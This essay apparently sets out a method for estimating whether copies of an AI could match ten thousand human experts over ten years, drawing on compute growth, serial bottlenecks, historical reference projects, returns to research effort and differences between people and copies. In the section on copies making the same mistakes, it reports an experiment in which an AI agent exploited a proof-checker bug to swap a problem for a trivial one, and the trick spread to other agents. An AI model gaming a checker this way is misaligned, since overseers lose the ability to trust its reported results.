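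The factor of ten is based mostly on prices. OpenAI charged $20 per million tokens for GPT-3.5 in late 2022, and less than three years later a better model cost about $0.04, a 500-fold fall. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* summarises a more recent estimate by Epoch AI that the price of answering graduate-level science questions at a fixed standard falls 13-fold per year. But prices also fall when hardware gets cheaper, and cheaper hardware is one reason that computing power grows, so multiplying the two rates counts some progress twice. Competition also lowers prices without changing how much computing a copy needs.

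MacAskill and Moorhouse also support the factor of ten by arguing that the cost of running a model of fixed ability falls roughly in step with growth in effective training compute, which combines physical computing with better algorithms. They put growth in the physical part at 4.5-fold a year and in the algorithms at 3-fold, but they also cite a 90% range of 1.5 to 11.8 for the physical part in 2022–2024. If the other rates stay the same, that range implies that the AI population grows between 11-fold and nearly 90-fold a year.

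Genewein and colleagues arrive at a lower rate. They multiply the yearly gains from better hardware (1.5-fold), more investment (2.5-fold) and more efficient algorithms (3-fold) to get 11.25, which they round down to 10. They warn that the true figure could be much larger or smaller. Over ten years, their rate compounds to a ten-billion-fold increase, which would allow more copies for every copy running today than there are people alive. At 25-fold per year, the increase would be nearly 10,000 times larger, so an estimator can't use the two rates interchangeably for a date ten years away.

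Neither paper treats continued growth at these rates as certain. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, AI research effort grows only 5-fold per year after it matches human research effort. Genewein and colleagues point out that more advanced models may need much more computing power per copy, and companies may use the new capacity for research rather than for running models. The rates describe growth in the number of copies of a *fixed* model that the hardware could support, so the number of useful copies will grow more slowly if experts' work requires the newest and largest model.

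Estimates of growth in computing power depend heavily on what is measured. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold between mid-2025 and mid-2026, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew only 2.6-fold. The first figure accounts for memory and communication between chips, which matter a great deal for agents that must keep track of a long history. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news article on the finding, reports that Epoch AI expects growth to slow, and that in one test with a real model, a GB300 chip delivered only about half of what the capacity index predicts.

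At the higher rate of 25-fold growth per year, the company in the example could run 25 million copies after one year instead of one million. By count, these would supply the 100,000 expert-years in three and a half hours instead of four days.

### When one step must wait for another

Now suppose that the team's ten years of work form a chain of steps, each of which occupies all 10,000 experts and has to finish before the next can begin. A million copies at ten times human speed would need one year to complete the chain, and so would 25 million, because there is only work for 10,000 of them at any moment.

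Suppose also that three of the ten years are spent waiting for experiments that nobody can speed up. The copies do the other seven years of work in 0.7 years but still wait three years for the experiments, so they need 3.7 years in total. The table gives the time for each kind of project, assuming the copies work human hours.

| Kind of project | 1 million copies, 10× speed | 25 million copies, 10× speed | 1 million copies, 100× speed |
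|---|---|---|---|
| All work can happen at once | 3.7 days | 3.5 hours | 9 hours |
| Ten-year chain of steps | 1 year | 1 year | 37 days |
| Ten-year chain, three years of it waiting | 3.7 years | 3.7 years | 3.1 years |

The same 100,000 expert-years can thus take a few days or almost four years. In general, the time is at least the larger of two quantities:

total expert-years ÷ expert-years supplied per calendar year

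waiting time + working years in the longest chain ÷ (speed multiple × relative hours)

With a large fleet, the second quantity is usually larger, so the longest serial chain determines how long the project takes and the total work hardly matters. Adding copies doesn't shorten that chain, but running them faster does, until most of the time is spent waiting. At Harris's million-fold speed, the copies would finish the seven years of work in under four minutes, but the project would still take three years because of the waiting.

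An owner with limited hardware has to balance the number of copies against their speed. Dean's 1,000 chips could run 440,000 copies at roughly 4 times the speed of human thought, on his scale, or 1,000 copies at about 117 times. The slower copies would take two and a half years to finish the ten-year chain. The faster copies could finish it in a month, but there are so few of them that they would need about ten months to supply all 100,000 expert-years. The best arrangement is in between, with around 10,000 copies, one for each expert, running as fast as the hardware then allows.

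Spare copies can shorten some chains by guessing the result of a step before it finishes. If a step has ten likely results, the company can have ten groups of copies start on the next step immediately, each assuming a different result, and keep the work of the group that guessed correctly. With 10,000 copies in each group, this takes 110,000 copies, including those still working on the first step, and it could cut the year to about six months. Guessing two steps ahead would take 1.1 million copies, slightly more than the company has. Guessing works only when someone can list the likely results in advance, which is hard in research that depends on surprises.

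An estimator should therefore find out how many expert-years a project took and which steps had to wait for which others. Published totals almost never include these dependencies.

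## How to estimate what the human team would achieve

The number of AI copies and their speed determine how much labour an AI could supply, but not what that labour would achieve. The estimator still has to judge what ten thousand people could do in ten years, and the best evidence is what real groups have done. A *reference project* is a real human undertaking whose size, length and outcome provide this evidence.

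### Choosing reference projects

The six projects in this table differ in almost every respect. Costs are in the money of the time.

| Project | People | Years | Cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | About 125,000 at the peak | 1942–1945 | About $2 billion | Working atomic bombs |
| Apollo | About 400,000 at the peak | 1961–1972 | About $25 billion | People on the Moon in 1969 |
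| Human Genome Project | More than 2,800 researchers | 1990–2003 | About $3 billion | About 92% of the human DNA sequence |
| Controlled fusion | Thousands, with no reliable total | Early 1950s to now | Tens of billions of dollars | Record-breaking experiments, but no commercial power station |
| Japan's Fifth Generation computer project | About 100 researchers at its central institute | 1982–1992 | Over ¥50 billion (about $400 million) | Prototype parallel computers, but not the reasoning, conversing machines it aimed for |
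| Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | One, with a former student's help at the end | 1986–1994 | A professor's salary | A complete proof |

Most people on the Manhattan Project and Apollo built factories, ran machinery or made parts, so the headcounts for those projects overstate the number of experts. The Human Genome Project's figure of 2,800 includes only researchers, but many of them worked on it for only part of its thirteen years. Even if all of them had worked full time throughout, they would have supplied about 36,000 expert-years, roughly a third of the 100,000 that ten thousand experts would supply in ten years.

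Matching projects by expert-years alone can be badly misleading, because some work is hard to divide. Wiles spent about eight years, or 16,000 hours, proving Fermat's Last Theorem. That is 1.6 hours of work each for 10,000 mathematicians, and nobody thinks they could have proved the theorem in that time. The human genome was easier to divide, and laboratories in six countries could sequence pieces of it at the same time.

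A project's success also depends on how much people know at the start. When the Manhattan Project began, physicists had already split the uranium nucleus and worked out that a chain reaction was likely. Apollo's engineers had rockets that reached orbit. Fusion researchers knew that light nuclei release energy when they combine, but not how to hold a hot enough gas in place for long enough, and they spent decades discovering new ways it escapes. The Fifth Generation researchers bet on computers built for formal logic, but no one had shown that this approach could produce a machine that could hold a conversation.

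An estimator should therefore pick projects that resemble the task in these respects, even if they come from another subject. A vaccine against a close relative of a well-studied virus has more in common with Apollo than with fusion, because its developers can list the steps before they begin. The best match for size is often a whole field rather than a single project. Genewein and colleagues note that their tens of thousands of experts are about as numerous as the people in an entire specialised research field or a large corporation, so an estimator can look at what such fields have typically achieved in a decade.

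### Correcting for the choice of successes

Four of the six projects in the table reached their goal, but this is not a reliable success rate for large, ambitious projects, because people tend to remember the ones that worked. A writer who wants to show what a determined team can do will usually mention only Apollo and the Manhattan Project. Choosing examples this way is the worst kind of error for a lower bound, because it makes the bound too high.

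Suppose governments start twenty ambitious projects and five succeed. Historians remember 80% of the successes but only 20% of the failures, so the estimator hears of four successes and three failures, a success rate of 57% when the true rate is 25%. An estimator who knows these percentages can recover the true counts by dividing by them: 4 ÷ 0.8 = 5 successes and 3 ÷ 0.2 = 15 failures. In practice the estimator has to guess the percentages, but even a rough guess is better than assuming that failures are remembered as often as successes.

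A better method is to use a list made before anyone knew the outcomes, such as a funding agency's record of the projects it started in a given year. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute published a list of seven famous problems, with a million-dollar prize for each. By the end of 2025, mathematicians had solved one. Later results on such problems include work by AI systems, so they no longer show clearly what people can achieve on their own.

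The same bias can affect a single entry. "One mathematician, eight years" correctly describes Wiles's work on Fermat's Last Theorem, but mathematicians had been trying to prove the theorem for more than three centuries, and Wiles started after Ken Ribet had shown in 1986 that it would follow from a conjecture about elliptic curves. An estimate of how long a good mathematician needs for a famous open problem should account for the people who tried and failed, and for whether the problem has reached the stage that this one had reached by 1986.

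The estimator also needs to define what counts as success. The Human Genome Project's leaders announced its completion in 2003, but other researchers did not fill in the last 8% or so of the sequence until 2022. The project met the standard its planners set, but it would not count as a success for someone whose task needs the missing part. Failures can also mislead, by making a goal look harder than it would be for a well-funded team. In 1976 the US Energy Research and Development Administration published a plan for fusion in which the lowest level of funding might never lead to a working reactor, and actual funding later fell below that level. Fusion's record therefore partly reflects low funding, and an estimator who imagines a team with all the money it wants should give that record less weight.

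### Brooks's law

Real projects rarely have the same number of people as the imagined team, so the estimator has to adjust for the difference. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, warned in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers have to learn the project, the people who know it best have to stop and teach them, and everyone has more colleagues to keep informed.

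A team of n people has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so a team of ten has 45 and a team of a thousand has 499,500. If every pair had to talk for an hour a week, each member of the ten-person team would spend nine hours a week talking, and in a team of 41 the talking would fill a forty-hour week.

No large organisation has everyone talk to everyone else. A thousand people could form a hundred groups of ten, with one leader from each group talking to the other leaders. That needs 4,500 links within the groups and 4,950 between the leaders, less than 2% of the number needed to link every pair of people. The drawback is that someone in one group may never hear about a result in another that would have saved a year of work. The formula is thus a worst case for how fast the work of coordination can grow. Brooks's law is also about people who join a project late, whereas the team in the expert-team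 comparison is usually complete from the first day and has ten years to organise itself.

Even with perfect communication, a large team's output would not grow in proportion to its size. *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay on AI that modestly exceeds people, considers a million copies of an AI as gifted as Einstein working on a single project. The copies would inevitably spend much of their time on routine work or waiting for experimental results. The essay leaves open whether their effect would be transformative or merely significant.

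### The returns exponent

Economists describe these losses with a single number. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, uses this equation for how fast a society's stock of ideas grows:

growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

A is the stock of ideas, which determines productivity, and R is the number of researchers. The *returns exponent* λ describes how output depends on the number of people working at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles output. If it is below 1, output less than doubles, for example because some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how much harder it becomes to improve on A as A rises.

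With λ = 0.5, 10,000 researchers produce 10,000^0.5 = 100 times as much as one researcher, so they equal 100 people who never duplicate each other's work. With λ = 0.75, they equal 1,000 such people. Over ten years, the team's 100,000 expert-years are equivalent to 1,000 or 10,000 expert-years without duplication. A real team of 100 also duplicates some work, so going from 100 people to 10,000 multiplies output by 10 at λ = 0.5 and by about 32 at λ = 0.75.

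Published estimates of the exponent can be much lower. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined many earlier studies and found an average of around 0.2, at which 10,000 researchers equal about six. That is hard to believe of a well-run team. The average mixes studies that measure research inputs in different ways, and the estimates tend to be higher when the input is labour, as it is here. Sequeira and Neves also found some evidence of publication bias. Still, 0.2 is a reasonable value for the pessimistic end of a range, and it is a reason to doubt an exponent of 1 that has been assumed without argument.

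One reason for the wide range is that λ is hard to separate from β. If research staff grow steadily and progress stays steady too, Jones's equation implies

growth rate of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of R

The historical record therefore shows the ratio of the two exponents but not either one alone. A field with many wasted researchers and easy ideas can produce the same record as one with no waste and hard ideas. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives this as the reason λ is difficult to estimate for the whole economy.

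The two possibilities lead to different forecasts for a team that suddenly grows. Jones finds that US data fit β ≈ 3 if λ is 1, so they would fit β = 1.5 about equally well if λ is 0.5, or β = 0.6 if λ is 0.2. Suppose productivity grows 2% a year, and a government then multiplies the number of researchers by 100 and keeps it there for ten years. Solving the equation for a constant research staff gives

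(final A ÷ initial A)^β = 1 + β × 0.02 × 100^λ × 10

With λ = 1, the decade brings as much progress as 69 ordinary years. With λ = 0.5 it brings 46, and with λ = 0.2 it brings 22. Even the highest forecast is far below the thousand years of the original staff's labour that the researchers supplied by count. The three forecasts differ only about threefold, though the researchers' combined output at a fixed level of difficulty differs fortyfold. The gap is smaller in the forecasts because a lower λ implies more waste but also implies, given the same history, that ideas have been getting harder to find more slowly.

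*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a more extreme example. In its conservative scenario, research effort grows fivefold each year, or almost ten-million-fold over a decade. Technology improves far less, about 50-fold, though that is still more than 300 years of progress at the usual rate.

### Moore's law and harder ideas

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known evidence that research needs ever more people to sustain the same rate of progress. The paper divides the rate of progress in various industries, products and firms by the number of researchers working on it. Its main example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Chip density grew by a steady 35% a year for decades, but by the end of that period, sustaining that rate took more than 18 times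 as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

Someone who uses a chip project from 1971 to estimate what the same number of people could do today will therefore expect far too much. How much of the 18-fold rise in the workforce is due to harder ideas depends on λ. If λ is 1, all of it is. If λ is 0.5, the larger workforce produced only √18, or about 4.2, times as much research, so ideas became about 4.2 times as hard to find and duplication accounts for the rest of the rise.

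Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find*, accept that research effort has risen much faster than productivity in agriculture and most other sectors. They dispute that this is evidence of declining researcher productivity, and doubt that models comparing the two can show whether ideas are getting harder to find. Caution seems reasonable in farming, because some research there only keeps yields from falling as pests adapt, which takes labour but adds nothing to measured growth. For the expert-team comparison, however, the explanation matters less than the number of people. If sustaining progress took 18 times the staff, an estimate based on the old staffing level is wrong whether ideas became harder to find or researchers were busy with something else.

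The ratio λ ÷ β varies widely between fields. It is about a third for the US economy but about 5 for Moore's law. For AI research it is uncertain, partly because people disagree about what to measure. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites estimates that the staff of leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year, while the efficiency of algorithms grew threefold a year for the first stage of training, or tenfold for the whole process. If staff were the only input, the threefold gain would put the ratio between 1.0 and 1.6, and the tenfold gain between 2.1 and 3.3.

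The companies also had far more computing power for experiments every year. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that estimates from such a period may credit researchers with progress that only the extra computing made possible, which biases the ratio upwards. The same problem affects any reference project whose equipment improved while it ran. Sequencing machines became much faster during the Human Genome Project, so a team of the same size using 1990 machines throughout would have achieved less.

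### Large and small teams

The returns exponent describes how much work a team produces but not what kind. In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), Wu, Wang and Evans measured whether later work replaced or extended what came before, using 42 million scientific articles from 1954 to 2014, 5 million US patents and 16 million software projects on GitHub.

For articles, their measure takes all the later papers that cite either an article or the earlier work in its reference list. If nᵢ of these papers cite only the article, nⱼ cite both and nₖ cite only the earlier work, then

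disruption = (nᵢ − nⱼ) ÷ (nᵢ + nⱼ + nₖ)

Suppose 60 later papers cite only the article, 20 cite both and 20 cite only its references. Its disruption is then 0.4. An article that replaced its predecessors in later citations would score close to 1, and one that later papers always cited together with its predecessors would score close to −1. On average, Nobel prize-winning papers were among the most disruptive 2%. Wu and colleagues also asked scholars for examples of disruptive work, and the papers the scholars named scored similarly high.

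As teams grew from one member to fifty, their articles fell by 70 percentiles in disruptiveness, their patents by 30 and their software by 50. About 8.6% of articles with one author were among the most disruptive 5%, compared with 1.4% of articles with ten authors. But ten-person teams were 50% more likely than average to write one of the most cited papers. Small teams drew more on older and less popular work, while large ones built on recent successes.

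Wu and colleagues found that most of the effect remained when they compared the same people's work in smaller and larger teams, which suggests that it isn't simply due to less original people joining large teams. Differences in topic explained only a small part of it. The pattern held in 90% of disciplines, with engineering and computer science the only consistent exceptions. Those fields may be exceptions because the database covers journals, and their researchers mostly publish at conferences. The study is observational, so the kind of idea may determine the team size rather than the reverse. For example, someone with an odd idea may choose to work alone because nobody else believes in it.

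The results also can't be extrapolated to a team of ten thousand. Teams of ten or fewer wrote 98% of the articles, and "team" here means the people named on one paper, not everyone working on a problem. An organisation of ten thousand could consist of three thousand groups of three or four, each free to pursue its own idea. An estimator who imagines a team organised like the Apollo programme should expect it to be good at developing known approaches, but should be more doubtful if the task needs a new one. If the team may organise itself however works best, the finding is no reason to expect less of it, though its managers would have to know whether the problem needs a new approach.

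### The slow corporations

None of this evidence isolates the effect of giving a team more people, more time or more equipment. Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland tried to isolate these effects in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), with a thought experiment about three AI companies that use the same total amount of computing, 10 million H100-years.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
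|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | One week | One year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a leading AI company | Typical of such a company after rapid hiring | Level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Chips per researcher | 625,000 | 2,500 | 1 |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company with 200,000 AI researchers who each work at 50 times human speed, so they do 50 years of work in one calendar year. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves in its week. If so, he argues, going from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp should also speed up progress by a factor of at least about ten, because working time grows by the same factor as in the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, and the number of researchers grows by a factor ten times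 as large. His best guess is that progress would be about 20 times faster.

The argument replaces a question about an unfamiliar future with one about a company worse than today's. Someone who thinks that SlowCorp would be crippled, but that AutomatedCorp would hardly be faster than NormalCorp, has to explain why present-day companies happen to be at exactly the point where extra labour stops helping. Greenblatt and Lifland imagine aliens who are 50 times slower than people. For them, our pace of research would be the hypothetical future, and they could use the same sceptical reasoning to conclude, wrongly, that it would bring little benefit.

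They also consider why the two steps might differ. People need time to get started, so a week may be worth less than a fiftieth of a year. Extra people may also help less in a company that is already large, so they made SlowCorp only five times smaller than NormalCorp but AutomatedCorp fifty times larger. This is roughly the same as assuming a returns exponent of 0.7 for the step from 800 to 4,000 people and 0.3 for the step from 4,000 to 200,000, because 5^0.7 and 50^0.3 are both a little over 3.

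A commenter on LessWrong objected that a thousand AI research groups might find the same twenty insights fifty times over, and thought a tenfold speed-up more likely than a twentyfold one. The authors' side replied that even with an exponent of 0.4, about the lowest they had heard of, 50 times as many workers would speed up progress fivefold, and the AIs are also 50 times faster. The average exponent in Sequeira and Neves is lower, at 0.2. The extra workers would then give only about a twofold gain, but the factor of 50 from speed would remain. So the number of people matters much less to this argument than the time they have.

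A stronger objection to the symmetry is that AI companies have adapted their methods to the amount of computing power each researcher has. A commenter asked what SlowCorp's staff would do with 625,000 chips each when they could not finish a normal training run in a week. A company that had always worked under such limits would have automated its experiments and designed training runs that finish in a day. SlowCorp as described would therefore do badly partly because the change was sudden, and AutomatedCorp has no advantage that corresponds to this part of the handicap. The commenter tried to imagine a SlowCorp that had adapted, but had no intuitions about it. I think this considerably weakens the tenfold guess, but not the broader point that time and labour matter.

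In the longest exchange, one commenter suggested that the scarce input is experiments close to the size of the largest current models, rather than computing power in general. Small models are too weak to show whether some methods work, and the commenter doubted that anyone could have developed reasoning models by experimenting only on models the size of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. If so, extra researchers would soon run out of useful experiments. The authors' side replied that a company could aim for a smaller model and run many experiments near that size, giving up perhaps four years of algorithmic progress for much faster research. The commenter agreed that this was plausible.

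Data from real companies have not resolved the dispute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, fitted two models to figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their baseline model, labour can substitute for computing power. In the second, which accounts for the growing size of the largest AI models, the two are complements, so more of one is of little use without more of the other.

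Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes an argument by Epoch AI that labour and equipment in US manufacturing are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.7. If the same held for labour and computing power in AI research, and both had equal weight, unlimited labour with fixed computing power would speed up progress by a factor of only about 5.7. The paper's Alignment Forum version includes a counterexample. Researchers whose only computer was a man with an abacus could have used the same formula to conclude, absurdly, that modern chips would speed up their work only about fourfold. The formula may hold only for small changes in the inputs, and the expert-team comparison usually involves large ones.

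Greenblatt's guess of 20 is well within the range of other estimates. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* puts the initial speed-up from fully automated AI research between 2 and 32, with a median of 8. These numbers rest heavily on judgement. The thought experiment's method also works for other projects. Someone who believes that Apollo would have reached the Moon only a year or two later with a tenth of its staff should not expect it to have arrived much sooner with ten times the staff.

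### Stating the estimate as a range

The estimator should give a range for what the team could achieve, covering plausible values of λ and several reference projects, because a single number hides these choices. The estimator should also say which evidence changed the range.

Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, and the estimator wants to know whether 10,000 could solve its central problem in ten years. One reference project suggests that the present staff would need 25 years, another suggests 50, and a third, which went badly, suggests 100. Ten times the staff work 10^λ times as fast, so the team would need the following number of years:

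| Time at the present size | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| 50 years | 32 | 16 | 9 |
| 100 years | 63 | 32 | 18 |

The estimate needs no separate correction for harder ideas, because the times at the present size already include them. The team finishes within ten years in only three of the nine cases. For the middle project, it does so only if λ is at least 0.7, so an estimator who answers "yes" because of that project is assuming λ is at least that high and should defend the assumption.

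Real estimates can have even wider ranges. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) estimates how long people without AI help or additional computing power would take to get from an AI that matches the best human AI researcher to one that is vastly better. The median is 19 years, with an 80% range from 2.3 to 380 years. Readers who saw only the median couldn't tell how little evidence there is for it.

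In the example, the estimator could write that the team would need between 4 and 63 years, and that either leaving out the project that went badly or ruling out values of λ below 0.5 would lower the upper end to 32. A reader who disagrees then knows whether to look for another reference project or for better evidence about λ.

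## How to correct for differences between people and copies of an AI

An estimate of what ten thousand experts could achieve applies to copies of an AI only if the copies have whatever the experts relied on. Experts have hands, employers and bank accounts, and they know things that nobody has written down. Copies also have advantages over experts, such as being able to start work with everything another copy has learned. For each difference, the estimator has to decide whether it makes the estimate too high or too low, roughly by how much, and what evidence would settle the question.

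### Limits that people and AI share

Many obstacles that writers raise against ambitious claims about AI would hold up a human team too. Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* lists five limits on what extra intelligence can achieve. Some processes in the outside world, such as the growth of cells and animals, take a fixed time. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where theorists have plenty of ideas but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict far ahead. People impose constraints, for example through laws. Physical limits, such as the speed of light, also apply.

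All five also apply to the ten thousand experts. A three-year vaccine trial delays people and copies equally, so it is a reason to lower the estimate only if the estimator assumes that fast copies could do the team's ten years of work in one year.

Amodei answers his own list of limits by separating the short run from the long run. An AI held up by slow animal experiments might develop a way to learn the same things from cells in a dish, and one that lacks data might help build a larger particle accelerator. He expects AI to find ways around most of the limits over time, though not to remove them, and he treats physical laws as absolute. That seems reasonable, but inventing a new method is itself research, so an estimate that relies on one should include the time needed to invent it.

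### Laboratories, money and hands

A copy of an AI has only the resources that its operator connects it to. This hardly matters for work done entirely on computers, such as writing software. However, copies without a laboratory could design a vaccine but not make one.

The usual reply is that an AI can hire people, for example by emailing a contract laboratory and paying for a test. Amodei's "powerful AI" can also operate laboratory equipment through a computer. Laboratories already sell experiments to customers who never visit them, so the reply answers much of the objection. But a copy cannot sign a contract in its own name, hold a medical licence or be sued, so a person or company has to take on these roles for it.

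The need to hire people for physical work also limits what copies can replace. Suppose 4,000 of the team's 10,000 members work at laboratory benches or in the factory. An operator with a million copies can easily replace the other 6,000 but still needs 4,000 people, who take months to recruit and work at human speed. An estimator should therefore separate desk work from physical work before multiplying anything by the number of copies.

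One test is to give the AI a budget and a company account, ask it to obtain a physical result such as a purified protein, and count the hours people have to spend on it.

### Skills that nobody wrote down

Much of expertise is *tacit*, meaning that experts cannot fully put it into words. An AI that learned mostly from text may lack it. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala, 2016) reviews research on how people acquire such skill. An experienced firefighter usually recognises the type of fire and knows what to do without comparing options. In an unfamiliar situation, the firefighter may first run through a plan mentally, for instance picturing how hard a rescue harness would press on someone's body. People develop both abilities through practice, but only if they find out how well each attempt went.

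Some fields provide much more of this feedback than others. Sotala reproduces a 1992 classification in which weather forecasters, chess masters and accountants perform well, while stockbrokers, parole officers and intelligence analysts perform badly. Weather forecasters face the same task every day and soon learn whether they were right, whereas an intelligence analyst may face a different problem each time and never learn the answer.

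Experts develop little skill in fields with poor feedback, so even ten thousand of them are a low standard for an AI to match. An AI can practise far more often than any person if the feedback is good and arrives by computer. The estimate of an AI's ability is most likely to be too high where feedback is good but slow and physical, as in surgery or growing a difficult cell line, because copies can't practise without the equipment.

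To measure the gap, an evaluator could have newcomers carry out a laboratory procedure, half following an AI's instructions and half following an expert's. If the procedure works 90% of the time with the expert and 30% with the AI, an AI-run laboratory will need about three times as many attempts. Comparing the AI's newcomers with experienced technicians would be less informative, because the newcomers' inexperience would lower the AI's results.

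### Experiments at the world's speed

Genewein and colleagues use the term *embodied bottleneck* for the need to check new ideas against physical reality. An AI could propose biological mechanisms very quickly, but confirming them takes as long as the chemical reactions and organisms do. AI researchers also have to wait for experiments, though less, even when the experiments run entirely on computers. As with the vaccine trial, the waiting inflates an estimate only if the copies have fewer years than the team.

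Simulation is the best reply. Genewein and colleagues note that where a good simulator exists, an AI can collect more data by using more computing power. They also suggest that a more capable AI might choose its experiments better and so need fewer. But they doubt that anyone can simulate new organisms or the weather precisely over long periods. A simulator of how people respond to a new vaccine would have to be built on data about people, which researchers get by running the trial. An estimator can test a simulator by withholding the results of past experiments and checking whether it predicts them.

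### Outcomes that nobody can predict

Small errors in a forecast of a chaotic system grow quickly. If the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, forecasting 20 days further ahead with the same accuracy requires initial measurements about a thousand times as precise, which more thinking can't supply. Sotala also cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock's long study of political and economic forecasts, in which experts predicted distant events no better than ordinary newspaper readers.

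Nobody can make predictions such as how a country will react over five years. The ten thousand experts can't either, so the expert-team comparison doesn't show that an AI could. An estimate is too high if its author credits the team with a plan that depends on such a prediction.

Even if people can't predict everything, they may still be able to predict better than they do now. In a forecasting contest Tetlock helped run, the best volunteers, known as superforecasters, were more accurate than professional intelligence analysts with access to classified data. They also predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the other volunteers predicted events 100 days ahead.

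The contest used Brier scores, which run from 0 (perfect) to 2. Always answering 50% scores 0.5. In the first year, the superforecasters scored 0.25 and the others scored 0.37. By the end of the second year, the superforecasters scored 0.07. Giving the actual outcome a 65% chance every time would score about 0.25, and giving it 81% would score about 0.07. The questions changed between years, so easier questions may explain some of the improvement.

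Sotala concludes that the limits of prediction still leave room for AI to do much better than people. This is plausible but doesn't help set a lower bound, which depends on what the human team could do. A useful test is whether experts in the field have a record of forecasting better than novices.

### Getting people to use the results

Another objection is that inventions change little until people adopt them. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society. They argue that AI methods, the products companies build with them, and the adoption of those products advance at different speeds. Adoption is especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool from the health-software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed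 accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and raised many false alarms.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think the usual concept of superintelligence is incoherent. The expert-team comparison doesn't depend on that concept, because it concerns only whether copies of an AI could do what a specified group of people could do.

Slow adoption would hold back the human team's vaccine too. It makes the estimate too high if the estimator assumes that everyone will have whatever the copies could invent, or if hospitals and regulators trust an AI's work less than the same work from people. The sepsis tool suggests that this distrust would sometimes be justified.

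Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that finding such a bottleneck should be only the start of an analysis. If clinical trials are the slow step in medicine, the analyst should next ask whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing and whether regulators could work differently. They criticise people who assume that superintelligence will remove all such obstacles, and cite Amodei's prediction of a compressed century as an example. That is a little unfair to Amodei, whose list of limits includes the constraints that people impose. But their approach is right for an estimator, who should give one date for the invention and a later one for its widespread use, and say what would have to change to shorten the gap.

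### Copies that make the same mistakes

Experts who trained in different places have different blind spots, so one may notice what another missed. Copies of one model all have the same training, so asking a thousand of them whether a drug is safe may add almost nothing to asking one. They can still divide up work, such as translating a thousand documents.

Statisticians have a formula for this. If *n* advisers each estimate the same quantity, and ρ is the correlation between any two advisers' errors, their average is as accurate as that of this many independent advisers:

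effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If the copies' errors have a correlation of 0.1, a thousand copies are worth about ten independent advisers, and at 0.5 they are worth about two. Adding copies never raises the effective number above 1 ÷ ρ, where ρ is the correlation. Human experts read the same textbooks, so their errors correlate too. If their correlation were 0.02, a thousand experts would be worth about 48 independent advisers, so the correction for copies with a correlation of 0.1 would be roughly a factor of five.

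Copies can also miss the same errors when they review each other's work. Suppose a copy misses 20% of the errors in a program, and half of those lie in a blind spot that all copies share. Three independent human reviewers who each miss 20% would together miss under 1%. Three copies would miss just over 10%, and a million copies would still miss 10%.

The size of the shared part is uncertain. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much identical models can gain from working together, even if each starts with different instructions. An operator can reduce the problem by mixing models from different companies.

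Copies don't always behave alike. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents proved mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly through the group, but several agents pointed out the cheating, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. An evaluator can measure how much errors overlap by giving copies and experts problems with known answers, then comparing how often two copies make the same mistake with how often two experts do.

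### What copies can do that people can't

Other differences, such as perfect memory, make the estimate too low. An estimator who wants only a cautious lower bound can ignore these advantages, but can't assume that they cancel out disadvantages such as having no laboratory.

An AI's greatest advantage over people is probably that it can be copied exactly. If training an expert takes ten years, training 10,000 takes 100,000 person-years, as much as the whole project in the running example. Genewein and colleagues observe that an AI company could quickly train one copy as a specialist by replaying many lifetimes of experience to it, then run as many copies of that specialist as the work requires. They contrast this with the 18-fold rise in researchers behind Moore's law. They estimate that an operator could run about 20 times as many artificial researchers within hours by reassigning computers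 from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones.

Copies can also share what they learn. An AI in charge of a company could communicate with every worker directly, without layers of managers. Copies can exchange complete records of their work, and identical copies could in principle exchange the parameter changes that result from learning. Most current models don't update their parameters once they are in use, so for now copies share notes and files. Genewein and colleagues also caution that watching someone else's decisions can teach less than making them.

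Staff turnover has a fairly small effect. If a tenth of a 10,000-person team leaves every year and each replacement needs six months to become useful, the team loses 500 expert-years annually, or 5% of its labour. The loss is greater if the people who leave are the only ones who understand some part of the project.

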